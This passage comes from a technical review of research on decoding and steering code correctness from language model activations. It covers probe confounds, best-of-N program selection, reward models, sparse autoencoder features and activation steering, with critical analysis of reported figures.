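On BigCodeBench, the directions did better than guessing only when the examples paired a benchmark solution with an independent attempt by a language model. Directions that detected who wrote a program, rather than whether it was correct, would produce this pattern. Ribeiro and colleagues instead suggest that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself is a different skill from judging independent attempts, which may use another algorithm. The results on rewritten copies count somewhat against the authorship explanation. A language model wrote some of the incorrect programs in that set and none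 of the correct ones, so the direction could have picked up the difference, but accuracy still didn't rise. However, each copy started from the benchmark solution and may have kept much of its style.

Part of the drop on BigCodeBench comes from the choice of layer, because the layer that best separates a solution from its mutant isn't the best one for comparing independent attempts. Choosing the layer on BigCodeBench's own candidates raised accuracy from 20 to 33 percent, and 33 percent is the fairer number to compare with 57 percent.

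Length may have contributed too. Deleting a statement was the most common edit on BigCodeBench, at about 31 percent of mutations, so the incorrect programs were often shorter. The most common edit on HumanEval was replacing a constant, which barely changes the length. A direction built from the BigCodeBench mutants may score longer programs higher, whether or not they work. Measuring accuracy separately for each kind of edit would test this. For the prompt probe in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, length explained little.

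### What the probe can learn by itself

A probe may also learn something that the model never computes. Suppose a model's activations encode that the task asks for even positions and, separately, that the loop starts at 1. A powerful enough probe could learn to compare the two and detect the bug, even if the model never makes that comparison itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn without help from the representation. Their probes predicted a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these labels, and a probe has to memorize them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task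 minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network did almost as well on random labels, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. This result favors simple probes, and Ribeiro and colleagues cite it to support using a single direction.

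*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method's assumption that activations contain nothing that helps a probe predict random labels. Activations contain the word's identity, so a probe that can extract it only has to look up the label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how compactly one can describe the labels using the activations, which penalizes memorization directly.

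The rival explanations in the first table are harder to exclude than memorization of words. Researchers normally test code probes on new tasks, which guards against memorization, but difficulty and style carry over from one task to the next. Shuffling all the labels, as Silva and colleagues did, destroys these patterns along with the correctness signal, so it can't show whether a probe depends on them.

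*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a better control for this purpose. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will lead to the right answer. Activations copied from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes with labels shuffled only among activations from the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average AUC of 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For code, one could shuffle the pass and fail labels among attempts at the same task. This would preserve each task's pass rate, so the gap between the real probe and the control would show how much the probe detects beyond task difficulty.

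Controls of this kind do not show that the model uses the information. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026, *From Brewing into Resolution*) had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B work out the results of short Python programs. They found the first layer where a linear probe could read the answer from the model's activation. They also found the first layer where, in addition, the model's remaining layers could produce the answer from that same activation without seeing the code again. When both layers existed, the second came 10.7 layers later on average, more than a third of the model's depth.

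Conversely, a model can use something that doesn't track correctness. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, asked two models whether programs were correct and searched for the part of the activation that controls the answer. In some layers of GPT-OSS-20B, they found six directions that almost completely determined the answer. Copying the activation's values along these directions from one run to another produced the intended answer in 91 to 95 percent of cases. But in a new programming language, a probe on these directions predicted whether the answer was right no better than a probe on six random directions.

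A common way to test whether a model uses a direction is to remove it and see if the output changes, but an unchanged output isn't conclusive. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction can't establish whether a model needs it. The same information may also lie along other directions, and the model could still use it there.

### A model's own attempts at the same task

Comparing only a single model's attempts at one task controls for both difficulty and authorship. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for how much an ordinary AUC depends on such comparisons:

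AUC = λ × AUC_within + (1 − λ) × AUC_between

Here λ is the share of success-failure pairs that come from the same task. AUC_within is the within-problem AUC, computed on those pairs, and AUC_between is computed on pairs from different tasks. With one attempt per task, λ is zero, so even a perfect AUC would not show whether the probe can distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same task.

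Bulut demonstrated this confound on math problems. A score based only on problem difficulty predicted whether solutions were correct with an AUC of 0.873, across 192,000 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Bulut also reconstructed a published probe that predicts success from the first few tokens of a solution. At the fourth token, its AUC was 0.849 overall but 0.496 when comparing solutions to the same problem, which is no better than guessing.

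Campos and colleagues made the same comparison for code. Qwen3-Coder-30B and GPT-OSS-20B each wrote ten programs per LiveCodeBench problem in Python, C++ and Java. Linear probes then predicted which programs passed, using either the activation at the end of the prompt or the one at the last token of the code:

| Model | Activation | AUC | Within-problem AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | End of prompt | 0.891 | 0.514 |
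| Qwen3-Coder | Last token of code | 0.895 | 0.620 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | End of prompt | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Last token of code | 0.864 | 0.781 |

The within-problem AUCs at the end of the prompt should be exactly 0.5, and the small deviations are presumably numerical noise. For Qwen3-Coder, probing after the finished code instead of at the end of the prompt raised the overall AUC by only 0.004, so a probe with no information about the program did almost as well. The within-problem AUC of 0.63 shows that the code did add a little information. GPT-OSS-20B has a considerably stronger signal, but when its probe was trained on one programming language and tested on another, the within-problem AUC fell to 0.62, about the same as Qwen3-Coder's, so some of what the probe had learned was apparently specific to the training language.

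Output confidence was a strong baseline. Campos and colleagues asked each model whether a program was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder's output confidence had an overall AUC of 0.815, against 0.844 for a probe on the activations from the same question. On BigCodeBench, output confidence reached 0.648 and the 2025 recipe 0.590. For Qwen3-Coder, output confidence also beat every trained method that used the same question, both in comparisons between programs for the same problem and in a new programming language. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* makes a similar comparison between probes and output confidence for models that refine a whole text at once.

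Even a probe that beats output confidence may be measuring the model's opinion of its answer rather than the answer's correctness. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) separated the two by collecting correct answers that a model rejected when asked about them and wrong answers that it endorsed. The experiments covered math and film trivia with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Lu built a direction for each subject by subtracting the mean activation of wrong answers from that of correct ones, then tested it on the other subject. In all eight tests, the direction tended to rank the wrong answers the model endorsed above the correct ones it rejected. Lu chose these conflicting cases deliberately, so the results don't show how often a probe would be wrong in practice, and they may not hold for code.

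The two programs for the odd-elements task present a similar conflict. Neither CodeLlama's output confidence nor its stated confidence favored the correct program, but the correctness direction ranked it first. However, the correct program was also the reference solution, so the example can't show whether the direction responded to correctness or to authorship.

Style and length can still differ between attempts at the same task. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with a simple classifier based on weighted word counts. Both were tested on 237 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. The classifier identified the correct answer in 76 percent of pairs and the probe in 71 percent. Campos and colleagues didn't compare their probes with a text-only classifier or with program length, so part of their within-problem signal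 may come from features visible in the code.

The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the headline scores suggest. When task and author are the same, the probe still carries some information about whether a program works, but the signal is modest for Qwen3-Coder, and GPT-OSS-20B's larger advantage mostly disappears in a new language. The HumanEval mutants show that a direction can respond to a single planted fault and also help with independent attempts, but the high BigCodeBench scores may depend heavily on who wrote the code. It is still unclear whether the remaining signal goes beyond surface features of the code and the model's own assessment of it.

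## Can the signal pick the best of several finished programs?

Even a weak signal may help in best-of-N selection, where the model writes several programs for a task and the user keeps the one with the highest score without running any of them.

### The ceiling and the floor

A selector can return a working program only if the model wrote one, so its success rate can't exceed pass@N, the share of tasks for which at least one of the N programs works. The baseline is a random pick, which succeeds as often as the average candidate, and a selector that does worse than this is harmful.

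For the odd-elements task, Codex had a 0.17 chance of writing a working program. If it writes ten independent programs, a random pick still works 17 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one of the ten works is 1 − 0.83^10, or 84 percent. A good selector could therefore make a large difference on this task. On other tasks it can make none, as in this invented example with four programs per task:

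| Task | Working programs | Random pick | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | 75% | 100% |
| B | 1 of 4 | 25% | 100% |
| C | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 33% | 67% |

A probe that finds a working program for task A but not for task B solves one task in three, which is no better than picking at random.

With two candidates, one can calculate the benefit from the within-problem AUC. If each program works with probability p, independently of the other, and the probe ranks a working program above a failing one with probability A, the chosen program works with probability

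p² + 2p(1 − p)A

For p = 0.5, the floor is 50 percent and the ceiling is 75 percent. Campos and colleagues measured a within-problem AUC of 0.62 for Qwen3-Coder, which would give 56 percent, and 0.78 for GPT-OSS-20B, which would give 64 percent.

### How the 2025 direction scores a program

Ribeiro and Devanbu tested this kind of selection on code, with the four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that the later robustness study also used. They collected last-token activations from pairs of programs, where each pair had a reference solution and a failing program for the same task, and used principal component analysis to find a direction at each layer. The prompt for these pairs didn't mention correctness. They kept the layer whose direction most often ranked the correct program first in a separate set of pairs. To score a new program, they put it in a different prompt, which asks the model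 to consider "the amount of correctness" and ends with the unfinished sentence "The amount of correctness is".

The BigCodeBench split was 46 tasks for building the direction, 46 for choosing the layer and 367 for testing. The HumanEval split was 15, 15 and 121.

They compared the direction with three other measures: the average log-probability of the program's tokens, the model's rating of its confidence in the program on a seven-level scale from "Very low" to "Very high", and the probability of the answer "True" when the model was asked whether the program was correct.

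In the one-in-four test on BigCodeBench, choosing by the direction identified the reference solution in 50 to 56 percent of tasks, compared with 25 to 38 percent for stated confidence and 24 to 41 percent for the probability of "True". On HumanEval, the direction reached 41 to 61 percent and stated confidence 7 to 41 percent, which for some models was much worse than guessing. These results depend on how the direction is extracted and may partly reflect who wrote the code.

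### Ranking a model's own programs

A user who samples several programs from one model needs a selector that works when all the candidates have the same author. For this test, each model wrote ten programs per task at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and higher values produce more varied programs. The table shows how often the top-ranked program worked, averaged over the four models:

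| Ranking method | HumanEval | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 53.7% | 4.6% |
| Output confidence | 57.4% | 4.4% |
| Stated confidence | 36.8% | 4.0% |
| Probability of "True" | 38.6% | 4.3% |
| RankEF | 56.6% | 5.4% |
| Direction from the same benchmark | 56.4% | 3.5% |
| Direction from MBPP+ | 41.1% | 5.2% |
| Direction from synthetic tasks | 59.5% | 5.5% |

RankEF is a separate, smaller model trained to rank programs by their text. Its training data includes the results of running thousands of programs. The BigCodeBench figures are low because the test contains only tasks that three stronger models had all failed.

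The direction from synthetic tasks did best on both benchmarks, although it came from only five tasks. On BigCodeBench, this reverses the order of the sources in the one-in-four test. The reversal fits the authorship explanation, since a direction from synthetic tasks can't have learned to recognize a benchmark author. Ribeiro and Devanbu suggest instead that a model's internal signal may be more consistent on the model's own programs.

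The signal has a small advantage. On BigCodeBench, the synthetic direction picked a working program in 81 of 1,468 cases (367 tasks for each of four models), compared with 68 for a random pick and 79 for RankEF. Ribeiro and Devanbu report that only a few of the differences in ranking were statistically significant. A user also wouldn't know in advance which examples to build the direction from, and a poor choice can give worse results than picking at random. For Qwen on HumanEval, the direction built from MBPP+ picked a working program 28 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for a random pick.

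Selection should also beat writing a single program at a low temperature, which takes less compute. At a temperature of 0.2, the four models' average pass@1 on HumanEval was 59.9 percent, slightly above the best direction's 59.5 percent. A higher temperature gives the selector more varied programs, but it can make each program worse. Qwen's pass@1 was 85 percent at the low temperature, while a random pick from ten programs written at the higher temperature worked 65 percent of the time. Selecting with the best directions brought Qwen back to 85 percent, which only made up for the loss from the higher temperature. Perfect selection would have reached 96 percent.

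On BigCodeBench, selection didn't fully recover the loss. With the best direction for each model, Qwen reached 7.1 percent, compared with its pass@1 of 7.4 percent, and OpenCoder reached 8.4 percent, compared with 11.4 percent.

### What the headline gains measure

Ribeiro and Devanbu nevertheless report large average gains over pass@1. On HumanEval, their strongest direction gained 21.3 percent, compared with 17.7 percent for RankEF. On BigCodeBench, the direction gained 51.1 percent, compared with 32.5 percent for random selection.

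These figures fit an average over shortlists of one to five programs, where a task counts as solved if any program on the list works. They can't be gains from picking a single program, because even the best direction scored below pass@1 for Qwen and OpenCoder on BigCodeBench, and a random pick scored lower still. A random shortlist can beat pass@1 because it gets several tries. On the odd-elements task, five random Codex programs would include a working one 61 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for a single program.

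The fair comparison is with a random shortlist of the same length. Taking the averages at face value, selecting with the direction solves 14 percent more BigCodeBench tasks than random selection (1.511/1.325 = 1.14). On HumanEval, it solves 3 percent more than RankEF (1.213/1.177 = 1.03). Ribeiro and Devanbu describe the HumanEval result as a relative gain of roughly 20 percent because they compare the two improvements (21.3 and 17.7) rather than the numbers of tasks solved.

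A shortlist can still be useful to a developer willing to check several programs. For Mistral on HumanEval, the direction's top five included a working program in 64.5 percent of tasks, compared with 59.5 percent for RankEF's top five and 67.8 percent for all ten candidates.

The direction is also much faster to set up. Building it and choosing the layer took 3.75 seconds on average, while reproducing RankEF took 162 hours of GPU time and 10 hours of CPU time. Scoring was slower, at 0.40 seconds per task compared with 0.20, because the model has to read every program again inside the scoring prompt.

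### Scoring activations saved during generation

A selector can avoid this second reading by using the activations that the model computes while it writes. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with SWIFT, a very small reward model (a model that gives each answer a numerical score).

For each token t, SWIFT joins the activations from all layers into one long vector h_t. Two linear functions turn this vector into a token reward r_t and a gate g_t, and a further step keeps the gate between 0 and 1. The answer's score is the weighted average

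R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t

The gate lets some tokens count more than others. Removing it lowered average accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 57.5 to 54.8 percent.

For Llama-3.1-8B, SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters, while the reward models that Guo and colleagues compared it with have 7 to 13 billion. The difference in training data is smaller, since SWIFT used 48,000 labeled answers for each dataset and model, and the others used between 160,000 and 1.5 million in total. SWIFT also needs new training data for every model, because activations differ between models.

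Guo and colleagues tested SWIFT on multiple-choice questions about code, but not on writing programs. Llama-3.1-8B answered 47.6 percent of the questions correctly with one attempt and 85.0 percent when SWIFT chose among 64. The best competing reward model, fine-tuned on the same 48,000 answers as SWIFT, reached 76.0 percent, so SWIFT's advantage doesn't come only from having seen similar questions.

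Choosing among multiple-choice answers is probably easier than choosing among programs. With a short list of options, 64 attempts will usually include the right one, but on a hard programming task every candidate may fail. SWIFT also gave some of its most extreme scores to the word "answer", the command that boxes the final answer and the marker that ends the response, so it may partly detect whether an answer is complete and properly formatted.

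In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a selector that used only surface features, such as length and whether there was a final-answer line, picked correct answers about as often as a probe did. The comparison covered the 39 test questions for which four sampled answers included both correct and incorrect ones. The probe picked a correct answer on 34 questions and the surface selector on 35, compared with 23 expected by chance. When every answer had to be in a readable format, the probe succeeded on 27 of 32 questions and the surface selector on 24, but 32 questions are too few to establish a difference. For programs, a syntax check would already remove many incomplete candidates, so part of the advantage over chance might disappear.

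In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) trained a selector with about 2 million parameters on activations from the ends of reasoning steps. They trained it only on comparisons between correct and incorrect answers to the same problem, so it couldn't learn to rely on problem difficulty alone. The selector then chose among eight Qwen3-1.7B answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school math problems. It picked a correct answer 86.3 percent of the time and had a within-problem AUC of 0.71. A text-only selector of similar size reached 82.2 percent and 0.52. But the text-only selector was trained from scratch, so a pretrained text model would be a tougher comparison. All their experiments are on math, and they leave open whether the method works in other domains.

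### When running the code is a better option

Ranking programs by the model's activations, without running them, makes sense mainly when a good test suite is missing, slow or unsafe to run. In *RM -RF* (2026), which concerns judging unit tests rather than programs, a model with 22 billion parameters predicted the results for a whole dataset in under three hours, while building and running the code took several days. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a production system needs a hardened sandbox, resource limits and network isolation before it runs code written by a model.

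Activations are one way to choose among programs when there is no existing test suite. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) lists four others: token likelihood, the similarity between the code and the task description, running the code, and asking a model to judge it.

When there are no tests, a model can write them. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) describes a procedure in which the model writes M tests for each of N programs, runs every program on all N × M tests and keeps the program that passes the most. The tests must be correct and must separate working programs from failing ones. In the odd-elements task, a test on the list [7, 7] can't expose the odd-position loop, and a test that expects 1 for [5, 8, 7, 1] is wrong and favors the loop. A model that misreads "even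 positions" could easily write both the loop and the wrong test.

Another option is to run all the candidates on the same test inputs and favor programs whose outputs agree with the others, which doesn't require knowing the expected results. In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026), this agreement predicted whether a program by Qwen3-4B would pass LiveCodeBench's hidden tests. The AUC was 0.71 with one generated input and 0.80 with twenty. Part of this may again reflect task difficulty, since working programs are more likely to agree on easy tasks. Agreement also fails when most candidates make the same mistake.

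A second model can judge programs without running them. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on pairs of passing and failing programs. When choosing among eight programs that ReasonFlux-Coder-7B wrote for each task in four benchmarks, the reward model was about as accurate as CURE, which generates and runs tests. The reward model took 0.31 seconds per task and CURE took 3.20 seconds, not counting the time to write the programs.

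Zhu and colleagues also report that the reward model's top choice was correct 79.8 percent of the time. But those programs came from the same kind of training records they used to build the reward model, so this is weak evidence about new tasks. On a version of HumanEval in several programming languages, choosing among eight programs written by Qwen3-8B raised accuracy from 30.7 to 34.8 percent for Python and from 26.8 to 34.8 percent for Java.

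The model that wrote the programs judges them less accurately. Campos and colleagues asked Qwen3-Coder and GPT-OSS-20B whether their own programs were correct. They averaged the share of working programs the models accepted with the share of failing ones they rejected, and got scores between 57 and 74 percent, where guessing gives 50. Letting GPT-OSS-20B reason first raised its score from 62 to 68 percent on a sample of programs but used about 1,100 extra tokens per program.

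None of these studies compares activations, generated tests and a second model on the same set of programs. The 2025 direction has no clear speed advantage over CodeScaler, since it takes about 0.4 seconds to rank ten programs and CodeScaler takes about 0.3 seconds to rank eight. Both have to run every program through a model with roughly 8 billion parameters. A selector like SWIFT avoids that step, but its accuracy on finished programs is unknown.

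Activations may be more useful for choosing which tasks to check more carefully than for choosing among programs for one task. Campos and colleagues recommend using such scores this way because within-problem AUCs were low in a new programming language. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, the average probe score of a task's programs predicted, with an AUC of 0.91, whether at least half of them worked.

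## Does adding a correctness direction to the activations produce better code?

The reported effects of activation steering on code range from a large gain in pass@1 to a clear loss. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model is writing, so the first program might be better, whereas selection can only return a program that the model has already written. Steering leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adds almost no computing time.

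### Adding a vector

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes a simple form of the method, which subtracts the activation for one prompt from the activation for a prompt expressing the opposite property, such as hate from love. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations pushes its text toward love. For code, the vector v can be a correctness direction. Each activation x at a chosen layer becomes x + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the model the other way.

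In the invented example from the first section, v was (2, 1). The odd-position loop had the activation (3, 3) and a score of 4.0, and the correct solution scored 4.9. Adding half of v moves the loop's activation to (4, 3.5), which scores 5.1. The loop now ranks above the correct solution, but its code is unchanged and still starts at 1. Steering always raises the score by α times the length of v, so the increase isn't evidence of better code. Finding out whether steering improves code requires having the model write new programs with the vector added, then running the tests on them.

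Researchers also have to choose which layer and which tokens to add the vector to. In the last layer, it can hardly affect anything except the next token, so most studies pick an earlier layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses layer 40, which leaves half the network to act on the change, and adds the vector at every token. *Steering Awareness* (2025) uses a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and adds the vector only at the last token of the prompt.

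If α is too small, the output doesn't change, and if it is too large, the output becomes incoherent. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) describes a model reviewing a C++ program that prints "Hello, World!". The model found no bugs without steering, but with steering it wrote that the program "is correct and contains a bug", blamed a "deprecated namespace" and then repeated the same meaningless fragment dozens of times. Values of α aren't comparable across studies, because some researchers keep the vector's original length and others rescale it. An α of 0.4 in one study can steer the model more strongly than an α of 29 in another.

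The most important control is adding a random vector of the same length as the correctness vector. Adding any vector changes the programs the model writes, and some of the new programs will work by chance. Without the control, these would count as corrections. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses this control and also fixes the direction, layer, position and strength before the final test, so that choosing them can't inflate the result. *From Behavior to Mechanism* adds a run with the steering strength set to zero (α = 0), which shows whether the software setup alone changes the output.

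### Sparse autoencoders and a feature for code errors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to separate correctness from the differences in length and style that subtracting averages also picks up. Its encoder calculates how active each of many features is, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activation x by adding up the features' directions:

f_i = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)

x ≈ b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + …

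Here f_i is the activity of feature i and d_i is its direction. Training adjusts all the other numbers to minimize

(squared distance between x and its reconstruction) + λ × (sum of f_i |d_i|)

The second term penalizes activity, so almost all features are zero for any one token. Ideally, each feature then represents one recognizable thing. In the invented example, where the first entry tracked correctness and the second tracked length, an ideal SAE would have one feature with the direction (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). Steering with the first would not change length, whereas steering with v = (2, 1) changes both correctness and length.

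In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

One feature in the smallest SAE responded to a Python function in which `right` was misspelled as `rihgt`. It also responded to the same typo in C and Scheme, but not in an English sentence. The feature was also active on code that divided by zero, added a string to a number or wrote to an invalid memory address. Templeton and colleagues conclude that it represents a broad variety of code errors, and they suspect that many other features also represent errors.

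They then steered the model by clamping the feature, which means holding its activity at a fixed value whatever the input. Clamping feature i to the value k adds (k − f_i) d_i to the activation, so it is a version of the steering formula. The test program was a two-line function that adds two numbers, followed by the call `add(1, 2)`:

- With correct code and the feature clamped to three times its normal maximum, the model predicted an error message.
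- With the misspelled code and a clamp of minus five times the maximum, it predicted the output 3, although Python would have stopped with an error.
- With the same clamp and an extra prompt symbol that invites a new line of code, it rewrote the function without the typo.

Steering repaired the code only in the last result, and Templeton and colleagues warn that this result depends on details of the prompt. In the second case, steering made the model worse at predicting what the code would do. The feature seems to control whether the model predicts an error, and the model can stop predicting one while the code stays broken. The results are also single examples on a tiny function, with no pass rates. Most of the errors that activate the feature would stop a program or stand out in its text. The odd-position loop does neither, so the feature may not respond to it.

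### One feature on 388 tasks

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how SAE steering affects the pass rate. They used the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and SAEs that other researchers had trained for it. Each prompt contained an MBPP task and its three tests. The model wrote one program per task at a temperature of 0, so its output was repeatable. They used half of the tasks to find features, a tenth to set thresholds and steering strengths, and the rest for testing.

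To detect errors, Tahimic and Cheng chose the feature whose activity differed most clearly between solved and failed tasks. For steering, they wanted a feature that acts like an on/off switch, so they compared how often each feature was active. They chose a feature in layer 16 whose activation rate was 22 percentage points higher on solved tasks than on failed ones. Both choices used activations at the end of the prompt, so the features may partly track task difficulty.

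The paper describes error detection as reliable because the F1 score is 0.821. But most of the programs fail, which makes a high F1 score easy to get. If a share q of programs fails, an alarm that flags every program has a precision of q and a recall of 1, so

F1 = 2q / (1 + q)

Gemma's pass rate was 29.9 percent, so q is 0.701, and flagging every program would give an F1 of 0.824, slightly higher than the detector's. The published percentages fit a test set of 388 programs, 116 of which work. If that is the test set, the detector's precision of 0.703 and recall of 0.985 mean that it flagged 381 programs, including 113 of the 116 working ones. Its AUC of about 0.6, only a little better than guessing, is a fairer summary of its performance.

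Tahimic and Cheng also conclude that the model represents errors but not correctness, because their feature for detecting working programs had an F1 score of only 0.504. But calling every program correct would score 0.460, so this feature beats its baseline, while the error detector doesn't. The error detector's F1 score rose to 0.986 at higher temperatures, which they take as a sign of robustness. Flagging every program as faulty would score the same if 97 percent of programs failed, which is plausible for a small model at a temperature of 1.4.

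The steering strength was chosen to fix the most failing programs, without counting the working programs it broke. At the chosen α of 29, steering fixed 4.04 percent of failing programs and broke 14.66 percent of working ones. These rates match 11 of 272 failing programs and 17 of 116 working ones, so the number of solved tasks fell from 116 to 110.

Some of the fixes were substantial. One task asks for a count of each character in a string. The original program returned zero for every character, while the steered program counted them in a loop. Steering also raised the share of attention on the test cases in the prompt by 14.6 percentage points, which may explain some of the fixes. If so, those fixes depend on the prompt containing tests.

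The control was a feature in layer 1 that didn't distinguish solved from failed tasks, added at the same α. A random vector in layer 16 would have been a closer match, because a push in layer 1 passes through many more layers. There is also evidence that an unrelated disturbance can fix programs. In a separate experiment, Tahimic and Cheng changed the model's weights so that no layer could write anything along a given direction d:

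W_new = W − W dᵀd

Removing the control feature in this way fixed 5.5 percent of failing programs, more than steering with the chosen feature did. Removing the feature chosen for incorrect code fixed only 2.2 percent.

Removing the steering feature had a much larger effect. It broke 83.6 percent of working programs, compared with 19.0 percent for the control. Tahimic and Cheng infer that the direction is necessary for generating code, and the damaged outputs support this, since functions had turned into comments or empty text. But because the model had stopped writing code in these outputs, the experiment doesn't show that the direction separates working programs from failing ones.

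### When steering pays off

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many programs already work. If a model solves a share p of tasks without steering, and Tahimic and Cheng's two rates apply, the net change in its pass rate is

0.0404 (1 − p) − 0.1466 p

This is positive only when p is below 0.0404 / (0.0404 + 0.1466), or about 0.22. Gemma-2-2B is above that threshold because it solves 30 percent of MBPP without steering, and a stronger model would have more correct solutions that steering could break.

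Tahimic and Cheng suggest gating, so that steering happens only when the detector expects an error. Suppose the detector flags a share F of failing programs and a share W of working ones. The net change becomes 0.0404 F (1 − p) − 0.1466 W p, which is positive when

W / F < 0.276 (1 − p) / p

The table shows what this requires at different pass rates, and the gain from a perfect detector that flags every failing program and no working one:

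| Pass rate without steering | Net change, always steering | W / F must be below | Net change, perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2.2 points | any detector that flags failing programs at least as often | +3.6 points |
| 30% | −1.6 points | 0.64 | +2.8 points |
| 50% | −5.3 points | 0.28 | +2.0 points |
| 80% | −10.9 points | 0.07 | +0.8 points |

At its published threshold, Tahimic and Cheng's detector flags almost everything, so its W / F is about 0.99 and gating with it would leave steering on for nearly every program. A stricter threshold could lower the ratio, but the last column shows the most any detector can achieve as long as steering fixes only 4 percent of failing programs.

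The calculation assumes that gating doesn't change the two rates, meaning that flagged programs are as easy to fix or break as the others. This may be wrong, because a working program that is flagged may already be close to failing, and a failing one may belong to a task that is far too hard for the model. The rates also come from a single feature at the strength that fixed the most programs. Weaker steering might break far fewer.

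Gating has worked for the related problem of generating secure code. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates* (2025) describes a method that steers the model only when its code is likely to be insecure. With Qwen2.5-Coder, the method improved the share of secure programs by 8.9 percent. It also improved performance on HumanEval by 2.1 percent, although the vectors were aimed at security.

### Reported gains

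*Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* (ICML 2026) makes the strongest claim for a general correctness direction. Its abstract reports that adding the direction raised pass@1 on MBPP+ by as much as 15.6 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct and 11.0 percent for the 7B version. Subtracting it lowered pass@1 by up to 12.9 and 11.7 percent, respectively. Pass@1 accounts for the programs that steering breaks as well as those it fixes, so the increases are net gains, which Tahimic and Cheng didn't achieve.

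It is unclear from the abstract whether the figures are percentage points or relative changes. If a model solves 60 percent of tasks, a gain of 15.6 percent could bring it to either 75.6 or 69.4 percent. It is also unclear how the researchers chose the layer and strength, and how random vectors performed. The phrase "as much as" suggests that the figures come from the best of several settings. If the researchers picked those settings using the test tasks, part of the gain is due to chance.

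According to the abstract, a direction that separates passing from failing programs must also have "geometric coherence" to be good for steering. This probably means that the differences between passing and failing programs point roughly the same way. The invented table in the first section shows how a direction can lack this. The first entry separates every passing program from its failing partner, but the three differences are (2, 4), (2, −3) and (2, 2). Their average, (2, 1), doesn't describe task A or B well.

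In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) report gains on narrower tasks. Their method, DuoSteer, adds two directions, one for code without a given security flaw and one for code that works, to individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. The correctness direction comes from about 400 pairs of secure programs for each type of flaw, with only one working program in each pair. Yan and Yao chose the heads by switching them off one at a time and measuring how much the model's preference for the better program changed.

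Three of the five flaws they studied come with unit tests, on 51 tasks each. The table shows the share of tasks that passed all tests before and after steering:

| Security flaw | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 86.3% → 78.4% | 78.4% → 74.5% |
| Code injection | 43.1% → 51.0% | 35.4% → 52.1% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 62.7% → 88.2% | 38.0% → 56.9% |

The pass rate fell only on cross-site scripting, where both models had high pass rates before steering. A higher initial pass rate leaves fewer failing programs to fix and more working ones to break, so the break-even condition would predict this pattern.

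Since DuoSteer adds two directions, these figures don't isolate the effect of the correctness direction. But for four flaws, Yan and Yao also tested Llama with the safety direction alone, at the same strength and on the same number of heads. GPT-4.1 judged whether the programs worked:

| Security flaw | Untreated | Safety direction only | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 72.9% | 54.3% | 61.4% |
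| Cross-site scripting | 90.2% | 78.4% | 82.3% |
| Improper certificate validation | 41.2% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 58.8% | 54.9% | 94.1% |

Adding the correctness direction helped in three of the four cases. In two of those, it only repaired part of the damage from the safety direction. The large gain was on unsafe deserialization, loading stored data in a way that could run an attacker's code.

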